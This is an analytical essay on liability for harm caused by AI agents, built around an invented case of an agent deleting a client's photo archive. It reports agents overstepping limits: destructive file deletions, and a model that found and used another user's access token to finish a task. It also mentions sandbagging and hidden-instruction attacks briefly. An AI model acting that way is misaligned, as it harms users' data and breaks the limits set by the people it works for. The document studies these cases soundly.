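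Others reach similar conclusions from different starting points. According to Abungu, Weil would let courts hold a developer liable if it could reasonably anticipate the general risk, even if not the specific harm. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) finds that AI mostly fits traditional liability rules. In *AI Agents & Liability*, Pan, Swaroop and colleagues propose using existing technical research to list the categories of foreseeable harm and the reasonable steps a developer can take against them.

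Abungu's claim about choice is only partly convincing. Nobody yet knows how to build a transparent model that is as capable as the leading ones, so developers couldn't have sold one instead. But they did choose to sell an opaque model for unattended work, and that may be enough for the argument. The proposal also covers only personal injury, so it wouldn't help the owner of the archive. Abungu writes mainly about developers who deploy agents themselves, which M didn't do.

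A more basic problem, the legal scholar Anat Lior says in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, is that with AI nothing is foreseeable and at the same time everything is. If the category of foreseeable harm is as wide as "an agent may cause harm", the model developer answers for every agent anyone builds, and negligence becomes close to strict liability. Narrower categories avoid this, and they work best when the developer has already measured the problem, as with agents deleting users' data.

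### Testing with tools and scaffolds

In Europe, what a developer can foresee also affects what it has to test. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

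Measure 3.2 commits signatories to evaluate what these models can do, what they tend to do and what effects they have, using methods at least as good as the state of the art. The methods can include set tasks, simulations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Some testing must be open-ended, so that it can reveal behaviour nobody was looking for.

Appendix 3.2 deals with elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. A tester who only chats with a model will miss much of what it could do with a command line and a few hours. Signatories therefore have to adapt things like tools, scaffolding and computing time to avoid underestimating the model and to guard against it deliberately underperforming. At a minimum, they must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario they are testing. They must also use scaffolding or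 tools equivalent to those in the setting where they expect people to use the model. To determine that setting, they have to consider the products they plan, and also any systems they know run on similar models, unless they can rule out a similar use of their own model.

A company that knows OpenClaw runs on models like its own can't easily satisfy that last requirement with tests in a chat window. But the tests concern very large dangers, not losses like a deleted photo archive. Every signatory must assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

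Developers also test for smaller accidents and publish some results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex has a section on destroying data. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered changes a user had made during the task. It therefore trained the model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. The model scored 0.88 on OpenAI's test for avoiding destructive actions, up from 0.76 for the previous model.

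A lawyer for the owner of the archive could use such a document from M's files to show that the developer foresaw the category of harm, could measure it, and could reduce it by training. The document would be less useful against a developer that had done this work well, since a jury might regard the work as reasonable care.

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from the same month, covers tests of the model writing code and operating browsers and computers as an agent, including attacks that hide instructions in the material it reads. Anthropic also reported that the model was sometimes too eager when Anthropic's own staff used it. In one case it found another user's access token, which works much like a password, and used it to finish a task.

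The tests mostly use the developer's own scaffolds or ones that researchers built for the purpose. Some of the protections belong to those scaffolds as well. OpenAI's card lists Codex's sandbox and its limits on network access among the safeguards, but neither goes along with the model when a customer calls it from different software. A good result in Codex may therefore say little about S's scaffold, which has no sandbox. (A later section looks at how much a change of scaffold alters a model's behaviour.)

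### Cutting off a scaffold

A developer that runs its model on its own servers keeps some control after the sale. Ramakrishnan points out that the developer can monitor for suspicious use, ask customers to verify their identity, and withdraw access from a downstream developer and any scaffolded model that depends on it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, it arranged for a weaker model to answer some sensitive requests. A developer can apply such a measure to every scaffold at once, including those it doesn't know about.

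Developers have cut off particular builders' access to their models. In January 2025 OpenAI did this to a hobbyist who had connected its voice model to a motorised rifle that aimed and fired on spoken commands. OpenAI said the project broke its policies.

The better-known restrictions on agent scaffolds had more to do with money and server load. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside tools that mimicked Claude Code so their users could run them on a flat-rate subscription. Google suspended customers who connected OpenClaw to its Antigravity coding service, and said the extra traffic was degrading the service for others. In April Anthropic stopped covering OpenClaw and similar tools under its subscriptions, because it hadn't priced its subscriptions for such heavy use. People could still run OpenClaw on Claude by paying per call.

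This weakens any claim by the companies that they can't tell which scaffolds are calling their models or do anything about them, though it doesn't show that they judged OpenClaw too dangerous. If M can identify a scaffold to charge more for it, a court may wonder why M couldn't identify one that runs deletions without the user's confirmation. The comparison has limits, because recognising a popular program is easier than finding out how each user has configured it.

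Developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, give up this control. Anyone can copy the weights, and people with modest skills can remove the safeguards. Ramakrishnan describes such a release as irreversible. Open weights may also make it harder to establish who caused a harm, and Lior says they are one reason why evidence of a causal link can be missing. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) asks who should pay when a business builds an agent on a cloud-hosted open model and the agent harms another company.

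Someone who favours developer liability can answer that a company chooses to publish a model and can make that choice carelessly. A developer that knows it can't withdraw a model has more reason to test it before release. Once the weights are out, the developer is in much the same position as Hobart after selling the grinder. It can publish a warning but can't make anyone read it. Some duties that are reasonable for a hosted model, such as watching for unsafe scaffolds, are impossible for a published one. But a law that imposed liability only where the developer had kept control would reward companies for giving up control.

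### Too many scaffolds to test

Every scaffold has its own tools, instructions and settings. A scaffold with 20 optional tools has over a million possible configurations, and different prompts and connections to a company's files add more.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts an experiment that shows how much an agent's surroundings can matter. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in its offices, where it sold metal cubes at a loss and gave discounts to employees who asked. Months later Anthropic tried again with better models and oversight tools, and the results in its offices improved substantially. The same system was then installed at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Anthropic had run the project with a partner, Andon Labs, and had tested the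 agent in a real office, but still hadn't learned how it would cope with a newspaper's journalists.

Gardhouse and colleagues see a similar weakness in the AI Act, which is based on the assumption that an AI system has fairly clear limits and stable risks when it goes into use. They argue that agents widen the gaps in information between the model's developer, the company that builds a system on it and the deployer. O doesn't know what M found in its tests. Making M disclose more would help O, but M still wouldn't know what O had connected or what was on O's storage system.

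Ramakrishnan adds that a little scaffolding or retraining can greatly improve a model's performance, and that people may discover the best ways to do it only after release. A developer can therefore run every sensible test before release and still have the results go out of date within months because someone else builds better scaffolding.

Negligence requires reasonable care, not complete knowledge. A court could expect M to test its model in the handful of scaffolds that account for most of its agent traffic, with approval prompts off if that is how people run them, and to repeat the tests when a new scaffold becomes popular. Many faults don't depend much on the scaffold. A model that deletes folders without looking for a backup will do so wherever it has a command line. M would not be liable for harm that its tests could not reasonably have predicted, so someone else or the victim would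 bear it. Under strict liability M would pay for that harm too, and Ramakrishnan expects developers to hold back useful models in that case.

### Reasons not to look

Ramakrishnan's most worrying objection is that liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks. Suppose an engineer at M wants to run 10,000 simulated clean-ups to see how often the model destroys something important. If it does so 20 times, M has a document showing that it knew of the risk. The client's lawyers can demand that document, and a jury that learns M released the model anyway may award punitive damages on top of compensation. A cautious manager might therefore prefer not to run the test.

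Negligence law partly addresses this, because a developer can be liable for what it should have known. If other companies test for destructive actions and the developer doesn't, its failure to test is evidence of carelessness. This works for familiar dangers but badly for new ones, where no other company has run the test and the injured person's lawyer may not know that anyone could have.

Ramakrishnan also proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, for instance by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. M would then gain less by not keeping records. But it might also face more claims, which would give it more reason not to publish anything that makes the model look flawed.

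For these reasons Ramakrishnan thinks liability alone isn't enough, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to ensure that developers look for risks before release. The EU's Code partly does this by committing signatories to test, and in many cases to bring in independent evaluators, even if the results are unwelcome. But the Code concentrates on the largest dangers, so the manager's temptation remains for ordinary accidents like the deleted archive.

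### What M would owe the client

In the invented case, the converter view made M responsible only if it had advertised the model for unattended file management, but on this view M can be responsible without having done so. Suppose that M offers tool calls to any paying customer, knows that people use its model in agents, and has seen in its own tests that the model sometimes deletes files without checking. M could then foresee the kind of harm that the client suffered.

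The client would then have to show that M was careless. The easiest claim is probably failure to warn, modelled on Liriano. If M's documentation didn't mention the problem, M could have added a warning in an afternoon. If it told developers to require approval before deletions and S ignored this, M has a good defence. The client must also persuade the court that a warning would have changed what happened. It might have led S to ship the scaffold with approvals on, but O never looked at the settings and would probably not have read M's documentation.

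A claim that M should have trained the model differently is more ambitious. It would depend on whether M could have reduced such deletions at a reasonable cost, and other developers' published results would be useful evidence. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would probably not help the claim, because the agent did roughly what the employee asked. But one version of the rule covers behaviour that goes against the developer's specific intentions, so it might help if M's published guidelines told the model to check before taking irreversible steps.

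The client could also lose for a reason unrelated to AI. American negligence law compensates purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, and a court might treat the €40,000 recovery bill as such a loss if it didn't regard deleted files as damaged property.

If M had published the weights, the client could fault M's testing and warnings at release, but not its failure to monitor O. If M had sold the model only for conversation and banned unattended use, the parts rule would protect M, and the ban would serve as a kind of warning. M might still have to explain why it kept accepting traffic that plainly came from an agent.

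A client who won a case against M might still not get much from it. If a jury divided responsibility between M and O as the first Liriano jury divided it between Hobart and the store, M's share of the €40,000 would be €2,000.

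## The view that whoever runs the agent answers for it

The first jury in Liriano's case put 95% of the responsibility on the grocery store, and people who want operators to answer for their agents would think that was about right. They mostly mean that operators should be liable to the injured person.

In the invented case, O's employee set the goal, O gave the agent a password to storage holding clients' files, and O would have kept the savings. If a junior assistant had deleted the same folder on the same instruction, O would probably have had to pay. It would be odd if O could avoid paying by replacing the assistant with software. The client can also find O easily, and may never have heard of M or S.

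The operator, O, also decides how often the agent runs, which neither M nor S can decide for it. Suppose that O takes every sensible precaution, but each clean-up still causes clients an expected loss of €5 and saves O only €2 when run nightly. Under a negligence rule, O has taken reasonable care and owes nothing, so it runs the agent every night. If O had to pay for all the harm, it would run a clean-up only when it saved more than €5.

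The converter view leads to the same conclusion in O's case. The two views differ over hosted agents. If a customer of Kilo points one at the wrong files, Kilo would be responsible under the converter view, but the customer would be responsible under this one.

### California's ban on blaming the machine

California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing, as a defence, that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The bill's definition of AI is wide enough to include O's whole agent as well as M's model, so the rule probably covers M, S and O.

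The legislature was acting early, since California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, reports no known case in which a defendant had successfully blamed the AI. Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to the governor from a co-sponsor, argues that a plaintiff would get nothing if a court blamed an AI system, because the system has no bank account or liability insurance. The letter compares the defendant to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who can't shift the blame to the dog.

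Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as banning any evidence about what the AI had done. The Senate amended it, and the opposition ended. The final text lets defendants raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and show that somebody else was at fault.

The plaintiff still has to prove every part of the claim, and the statute doesn't divide liability among the people who developed, modified and used the system. The permitted arguments can also come close to the forbidden one. O can't avoid liability by arguing that the agent chose to delete the folder, but it can argue that no reasonable firm would have foreseen the deletion. That argument would probably fail here, because deleting things is the obvious way to free up space, but it would be a serious one if the agent had broken into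 another company's servers to store the files there.

The law firm Baker Botts thinks AB 316 makes explicit what courts would probably have concluded anyway. The statute gives the operator view limited support, because M can't use the same excuse either.

### Singapore's guidance for operators

Singapore has gone further in describing what operators should do, though only as guidance. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework says organisations that deploy agents "remain accountable for the decisions and actions of agents". It isn't a liability statute, so "accountable" doesn't settle who would have to compensate the client.

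IMDA recognises that operators depend on model developers, platform providers and tool suppliers. It tells them to settle each party's obligations by contract and to ask vendors for features such as logs of tool calls. If a vendor can't provide these, the operator should consider another product or give the agent less access.

Following much of the advice would have saved the client's archive. Operators should give an agent only the access it needs and require human approval before irreversible actions. IMDA listed permanently deleting data as an example of such an action from the start. Operators should enforce limits through the system's access controls where possible, because a model might not follow an instruction in its prompt. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should block it.

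In one of the framework's case studies, the business automation company Dayos scored each kind of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a human could realistically check each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

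The May version also covers OpenClaw, whose settings IMDA describes as permissive by default. IMDA advises organisations to tighten them and keep the software away from machines with sensitive data. O did more or less the opposite with S's scaffold. Courts outside Singapore don't have to follow this guidance, and Singaporean courts might not have to either, but the client's lawyer could use it to show what careful operators do.

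### What the developers' terms require

Model developers' contracts put the same duties on the operator, in language that favours the developer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what the company's agents do on their behalf, including purchases. Users must also oversee the agent in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences, including by setting limits and reviewing its actions.

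Those clauses cover OpenAI's own agentic features. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older contract for firms that build on its models, shows how a developer can treat someone in O's position. The customer was responsible for everything that happened under its account and had to check the model's output, with human review where appropriate. OpenAI promised that its services would match their documentation, but otherwise supplied them "as is" and did not promise that the output would be accurate.

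The contract also contained indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses from a claim. OpenAI promised to cover claims that its services infringed intellectual property, while the customer promised to cover the much wider category of third-party claims related to the customer's application. OpenAI's current terms still exclude many cases from its promise about output, for example if the customer ignored safety features or combined the output with another company's product. An agent built on S's scaffold could easily fall outside that promise.

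One version of Anthropic's consumer terms similarly makes the user responsible for all "Actions", Anthropic's word for what the model does on the user's instructions. The indemnity clause, which ConductAtlas' *Claude.ai Terms of Service* (2026) reproduces, covers claims over those actions and over products the user builds with the service.

Suppose M used terms like OpenAI's older ones, and O had paid M €3,000 over the past year. Those terms capped most claims at the last 12 months' fees, but the cap didn't apply to indemnities. If O paid the client €40,000 and then showed that M had broken the contract, O could usually recover no more than €3,000. If the client sued M and won, M could ask O for the whole €40,000. (Many American courts won't make one party pay for another's carelessness unless the contract says so clearly, so M might not get it.)

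These terms don't bind the client, who never agreed to them. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz point out that such terms don't bind regulators either, and that courts may be sceptical of a disclaimer from a company that designed or controlled the agent in practice. If the client sues M and wins, the indemnity gives M a claim against O, but that claim is worth nothing if O is bankrupt.

The terms are also weak evidence that operators *ought* to bear the loss, because the developers wrote them and most customers can only accept them or go elsewhere.

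### Employers, employees and software

The comparison with the junior assistant relies on vicarious liability, under which an employer answers for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The employer can be liable even if it hired, trained and supervised the employee well.

This rule is hard to apply to software. Vicarious liability normally requires a wrong by the employee, but a program owes nobody a duty of care, so in law it can't be careless. The wider law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, generally requires the agent to consent to the role. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz therefore expect courts to ask whether the company that deployed the AI authorised what it did. The company might have done so with a direct command, through the software's settings, or by repeatedly letting the software do that kind of job.

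A court could treat the agent as a tool, in which case O is liable only if O itself was careless. Or it could ask whether a human assistant who behaved like the agent would have been careless, and hold O liable if so. The choice matters most when O took every precaution and the agent still did something foolish, because the client would bear the loss under the first approach and O would bear it under the second.

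Employers can also escape liability when an employee acts for their own purposes. The equivalent for an agent isn't obvious. An agent that hacks a stranger's server to finish an assigned task is arguably still working for its operator, even if the operator didn't want it to do that.

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a blog post, proposes treating whatever an AI does as the act of whoever deploys it, in criminal as well as civil law. The post uses "deployer" to mean whoever runs the model itself, who may not be the agent's operator. Somebody who runs DeepSeek's model at home would answer for what it does, but M would answer for O's agent because M hosts the model. One commenter objected that people could set up a company solely to hold the liability. The same objection applies to operator liability, since an operator could put its agents in a subsidiary with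 no money.

That puzzle doesn't arise with O's human employee. If the employee was careless in telling an agent to free up space on a drive full of clients' files, O is vicariously liable for that instruction in the ordinary way.

### Moffatt and Mobley

The best-known ruling against blaming the software came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its policy required him to apply before the flight. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy. The tribunal rejected this defence in 2024, writing that it made no difference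 whether the information came "from a static page or a chatbot", and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* supports the operator view on a narrow point. The airline couldn't deny responsibility for a chatbot it had put on its own website. But the tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it didn't impose liability without fault. Moffatt was also a customer who relied on the chatbot's statement, whereas an agent may harm someone who never dealt with its operator. No supplier of the chatbot was a party, so the tribunal had no reason to consider whether one should share liability.

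*Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California, shows that a supplier can be a defendant too. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination after many of those employers turned him down. In 2024 the judge let claims against Workday proceed on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent, in the older legal sense of the word. American discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents, and employers had allegedly handed Workday part of the job of rejecting candidates.

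In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed the age-discrimination claim against Workday to proceed as a collective action. That decision did not determine whether Workday discriminated, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz mentioned no ruling on that question when it wrote about the case in June 2026. The firm considers the case significant because an AI vendor may be directly liable alongside the company that deploys its product.

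The theory wouldn't help O's client much, because it depends on the wording of employment statutes. But it weakens the idea that the operator is always the natural defendant. Under that idea, an applicant rejected by hundreds of employers would have to sue each one separately, even though the same software may have produced all the rejections.

### Operators who can't judge what they run

The operator view works best when the operator is a capable organisation. According to IMDA, the drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, confines vendors' agents to the vendors' own platforms by default and puts its most autonomous agents through extra review and testing. A pensioner who installs OpenClaw to sort emails can't do anything comparable, inspect the model, or tell whether the scaffold's defaults are sensible.

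Users may not be the only people giving the agent instructions. The legal scholar Christina Lee uses the term "shadow principals" for developers who secretly keep influence over agents that supposedly work for the user. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises her article, gives the example of a shopping agent whose developer set it up to favour shops that share revenue. The user never sees those instructions. If the agent then buys something dangerous for a friend, it seems wrong to say the user simply chose it.

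Defenders can reply that people can drive carefully without understanding a gearbox. Similarly, a pensioner who knows nothing about language models can still decide not to give an agent the only copy of somebody else's photographs. This is partly right, but cars have to meet safety standards and most countries make drivers buy insurance, while an insurer may exclude the losses an agent's operator faces.

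Approval prompts are the operator's main safeguard, but people may approve actions without reading them. In the earlier example, one clean-up in 500 destroys something valuable, so an employee might approve hundreds of harmless deletions before a bad one appears. IMDA warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has usually been right. It suggests recording how often reviewers reject an action and how long they take to decide, since someone who approves everything within two seconds probably isn't reading.

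Even poor review can be worthwhile. The expected loss was €80 per clean-up, so a prompt that stopped only one bad deletion in ten would save €8 on average and cost a euro or two of working time. O therefore still looks careless for leaving the prompts off. But if O had turned them on and a tired employee had clicked "yes", the prompt would mainly have made it possible to blame the employee.

How well an approval prompt works also depends on who designed it. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complicated commands and any side effects in plain language before asking for approval. A scaffold that shows only the raw command gives an ordinary user little to judge it by. If that user approves something harmful, the scaffold developer is partly at fault.

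### When ordinary tort law is enough

These difficulties may not require a special law. Herbosch, who asks which liability rules would benefit society most, argues that AI agents raise distinct problems mainly in two situations, and that existing tort law needs little change elsewhere.

One is highly complex systems. If O had bought five agents from five vendors and the agents had passed the job among themselves, a court would struggle to say what O should have done differently, or which agent caused the loss. Herbosch thinks the law has handled similar uncertainty before, in medical malpractice cases where nobody can be sure that better treatment would have saved the patient. He also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That would help plaintiffs, because American manufacturers are liable for such defects even if they took every care, but it would mostly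 affect M.

The other situation arises when much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. For example, a charity might run an agent that corrects errors in public maps. Each run is worth €50 to the public and €5 to the charity, and causes an expected €10 of harm. Society gains a net €45 per run, but a charity that had to pay for all the harm would lose €5 per run and stop. Making the operator pay for everything can therefore be a mistake, even though the operator caused the harm.

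O can't use either argument. It ran one agent on a simple job and kept the savings, so on this reasoning an ordinary negligence claim should be enough.

Herbosch also distinguishes victims by how much control they had, contrasting a driver who chooses an autonomous car with a hospital patient who doesn't know that AI is involved. The client resembles the patient. If the agent had deleted only O's own files, O would have had a much weaker claim to compensation from anyone else, because O chose to use the agent.

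### What O would owe the client

On this view, O pays the client the full €40,000. In a negligence claim, the client can point to the missing approval prompts, the access to clients' files and the lack of a usable backup, and O holds most of the evidence on all three. If O had agreed to look after the archive, the client could sue for breach of contract instead. That would avoid the rule on purely financial loss, although O's own terms might limit what it owes.

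Even under AB 316, O could argue that M or S was partly at fault, or that the client should have kept a second copy.

The result is harder to accept if O was careful. Suppose O had turned the prompts on and tested them, but a bug in S's scaffold skipped the prompt for this one command. O would have a good defence to negligence, and the client might recover nothing from O. Strict liability would make O pay. That seems acceptable for a firm that can add the cost of the risk to its prices, but the same rule would apply to a pensioner whose agent deleted a neighbour's photographs from a shared folder. The pensioner had no better chance of finding the bug than the neighbour did.

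## The view that the law should share responsibility or assign it in advance

Each of the three views so far holds one party responsible, which is awkward when the harm comes from a combination nobody chose. In the invented case, the client lost an archive through the combination of the model's command, S's default settings and O's password. The command would have been harmless as a suggestion to someone who checked it, the settings do no damage on an empty test machine, and employees could have used the password for years without losing a file.

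Writers on technology and law call this the problem of many hands. Gardhouse and colleagues think agents make it worse, because each party controls and understands only part of the agent and none has to answer for the whole risk. The AI Act gives each role its own duties, but it relies on companies further down the chain to manage risks with whatever their suppliers disclose. A document about M's model would be of little use to O if O needed a way to watch the agent and stop it. The gap is bigger for tool makers, which the Act treats as neither model providers nor system providers and so leaves mostly to contracts. Contracts tend to favour whoever has more bargaining power. According to Interface's policy brief on agents and liability, *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), companies that deploy AI often carry an unfair share of the legal burden for that reason.

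Some people conclude that courts should divide the loss among everyone who was careless. Others want the law to make a specific party responsible before the agent runs.

### Dividing the €40,000

Suppose a court finds that M, S and O were all careless and assigns 20% of the fault to M, 30% to S and 50% to O, but S has no money.

Under proportional liability, each party owes only its own share. M pays €8,000 and O pays €20,000. S owes €12,000 but can't pay it, so the client recovers €28,000 of the €40,000.

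Under joint and several liability, the client can demand the full €40,000 from any of the three, and whoever pays can then claim contributions from the others. The client recovers everything, and M and O absorb S's €12,000. If they split that share by fault, two parts to five, M pays about €11,430 in total and O about €28,570. Without such a split, how much each pays depends largely on whom the client sues. The table also shows what happens if O goes bankrupt too.

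| Rule | M pays | O pays | Client bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | €8,000 | €20,000 | €12,000 |
| Joint and several, M and O split S's share by fault | €11,430 | €28,570 | nothing |
| Joint and several, M pays first and recovers only O's own share | €20,000 | €20,000 | nothing |
| Proportional, O also bankrupt | €8,000 | nothing | €32,000 |
| Joint and several, O also bankrupt | €40,000 | nothing | nothing |

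American states mix these rules. Texas generally makes a defendant liable for the whole loss only if its share of the fault exceeds 50%. O, at exactly 50%, would owe only its own part, and the client would be €12,000 short. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses, such as a repair bill, but not for pain and suffering. The client could therefore collect everything there, if the law of negligence covers this kind of loss.

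The choice of rule also changes what O is willing to spend on safety. If one clean-up in 500 goes wrong, as assumed earlier, each clean-up costs O an expected €40 under proportional liability and about €57 under joint and several liability with the split. Consider a safeguard that costs O €50 per clean-up and prevents the whole €80 expected loss. It is worth having, but O would buy it only under the joint rule. At €70, O wouldn't buy it alone under either rule. M and O could still gain by sharing the cost under the joint rule, since between them they face the full €80, but not under the proportional rule, where they face only €56. (All this assumes that M and S stay as careless as before. If they took proper care, O would be the only party at fault and would have reason enough to buy the safeguard.)

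Joint liability also gives O a reason to care whether its suppliers can pay. If S could pay, each accident would cost O €20,000 instead of €28,570. O should therefore be willing to pay up to €17 more per clean-up for an equally safe scaffold from an insured company. Under proportional liability O owes €20,000 either way, so it has no financial reason to choose that scaffold over the free one.

### Paying for other people's mistakes

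M can object that, under the joint rule, it would owe €40,000 for a fifth of the fault when neither O nor S can pay. Claimants' lawyers know which party has money, so they would look for some small failing by the model developer in nearly every case about an agent. M would then raise its prices for everyone.

Defenders of the rule can reply that someone has to cover a bankrupt party's share, and that the only alternative to M is the client, who did nothing wrong. M chose to do business with O, charged it for every call the agent made, and could have protected itself by asking for proof of insurance first, while the client had no means of protection. This is a fairly good answer when M bears 20% of the fault, but at 2% M seems to be paying mostly because it is solvent.

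A threshold like the one in Texas deals with the 2% case, but it makes liability depend heavily on a percentage that juries have to estimate. The New York juries described earlier put 67% of the fault on the post-hole digger's suppliers but only 5% on the meat grinder's maker. The facts of those cases differed, but a lawyer advising M could still hardly predict which side of a threshold M would fall on, and in the worst case that decides whether M pays €8,000 or €40,000. Splitting a missing share by fault is less harsh, because a small error in the percentages changes M's bill only slightly.

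### Agents that pass work to other agents

Suppose that O's agent, instead of doing the whole job itself, had sent the request to a storage agent from a second company, which passed the deletions to an agent from a third, and that nobody at O had picked either company. Anita Srinivasan, writing on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog in June 2026, argues that existing liability rules aren't ready for such a case. The rule for makers of parts assumes that someone designed the finished product and knew what was in it, but here a program put the product together while it was running. California's AB 316 stops all three companies from blaming the AI, but doesn't specify how a court should divide the loss between them.

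Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose a rule for such cases, and offers joint and several liability, proportional fault, and a presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility. The orchestrating agent receives the user's request and hands out the work. Its developer could rebut the presumption with evidence that another company was to blame. Srinivasan doesn't say which option is best.

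The presumption would spare the client from working out which of three agents went wrong when all the evidence is on other people's computers. It would also give the orchestrating agent's developer a reason to keep good records, since the developer would need them to rebut the presumption. The presumption works less well with free software. If S's scaffold hands out the work, S is arguably the developer, and the client gets an easier claim against the one party with no money. A legislature would also have to decide whether "developer" means S, who wrote the loop, or M, who trained the model that chose where to send the work.

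Srinivasan puts more weight on evidence than on the choice of rule, and argues that regulators should require a record every time one agent hands work to another. The record would show which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would also need an identity that can be traced to its developer, because otherwise the record could name an agent that nobody can be linked to. Some of the technology already exists, though no law yet requires companies to use it. The OpenTelemetry project has published a common way to record agents' actions and tool calls, and the US standards agency NIST made agent identity a research priority in February 2026.

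Good records would help a court find out what happened, but they wouldn't determine the 20%, 30% and 50% shares used above. Even if M's servers and O's scaffold together held a copy of every command in the original case, the parties would still disagree about how much each was to blame.

### Named entities for self-driving vehicles

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* assigns responsibility in advance, at least the regulatory kind. Every vehicle that the government authorises to drive itself must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times, with general responsibility for making sure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. The entity must be of good repute, in good financial standing and competent to do the job, and a public register records who it is. An authorisation takes effect only once it is in the register, so in principle a vehicle can't lawfully drive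 itself while its suppliers are still disputing who is responsible for it.

The Act covers vehicles "designed or adapted" to drive themselves, so it can apply to vehicles that someone has converted. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it with a view to stepping in immediately. O's agent would have met a similar test, because nobody was watching when it deleted the folder.

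The government can also license an operator for vehicles that travel with nobody in charge on board, and the operator has to detect and respond to problems during the journey. One party is therefore answerable for the technology and another for its daily use, though one company can be both. The Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), suggests that an entity might prove its financial standing with a bank balance, an overdraft or insurance. The money would have to cover software updates, penalties and redress orders. This requirement would exclude S, but not a small firm with a decent insurance policy.

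Nobody has tested this approach yet, because the authorisation rules aren't in force. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

### Australia's rules for systems added after sale

Australia is drafting a law that deals with converters more directly. According to the Department of Infrastructure's *Automated vehicles*, a certified corporation will be responsible for the safety of an automated driving system throughout its working life, whether somebody installs the system before or after the vehicle goes on the road.

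*Automated vehicle safety reforms*, a 2024 consultation paper from the National Transport Commission, gives the fullest account of the plan. Before anyone could add a driving system to a car already in use, a corporation would have to be certified to answer for that system. It wouldn't have to be the company that designed the car or the system. It would need a corporate presence in Australia, the money to meet its obligations (including suitable insurance), and the ability to record data that would help determine liability for a crash. It would also have to show that the installation wouldn't stop the rest of the car from meeting the standards it met when new. Because used cars vary, the regulator might limit the cars' age or mileage, or inspect a sample. Installing a system without certification would be an offence, except for installers working under a certified corporation's instructions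 with the regulator's approval.

In the paper, installation after sale includes both fitting new hardware or software to an ordinary car and switching on a system that the manufacturer built in but left inactive. Tesla (2024) objected to including the second. It accepted that switching on such a system should need certification, but didn't think this was adding anything "aftermarket" when the hardware had been in the car from the start. Tesla thought third-party kits deserved special attention, particularly where the car already had a certified system.

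The same disagreement could easily arise over agents. A model that its developer has trained to use tools is like Tesla's car, with the equipment installed but not yet turned on. An older chat model in somebody's homemade loop is more like a car fitted with a third party's kit. Under the Australian plan, nobody has to decide which of these counts as a real conversion, because somebody must be certified in both cases.

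### Insurance that pays first

A named entity gives a regulator someone to deal with, but the client still needs €40,000. For vehicles, Britain handles compensation mainly through compulsory insurance. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide to the Act, explains that insurers will meet other road users' claims under a 2018 law. The government will also be able to order regulated companies to provide redress when they break the rules and road users suffer loss, or even "annoyance".

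Interface proposes something similar for agents. A specialised insurer would pay the victim promptly and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. In the invented case, O's insurer would pay the client €40,000 and then pursue M and S. It would recover nothing from S and would bear that loss itself.

O would pay for this in its premiums. At an expected loss of €80 per clean-up, covering an agent that runs every night would cost about €29,200 a year before the insurer's own expenses. If an attentive employee could catch nine in ten bad deletions, the expected loss would fall to €2,920 a year. The approval prompts would cost €2 each, or €730 a year. An insurer that knew these figures would either require the prompts or charge O much more for leaving them off.

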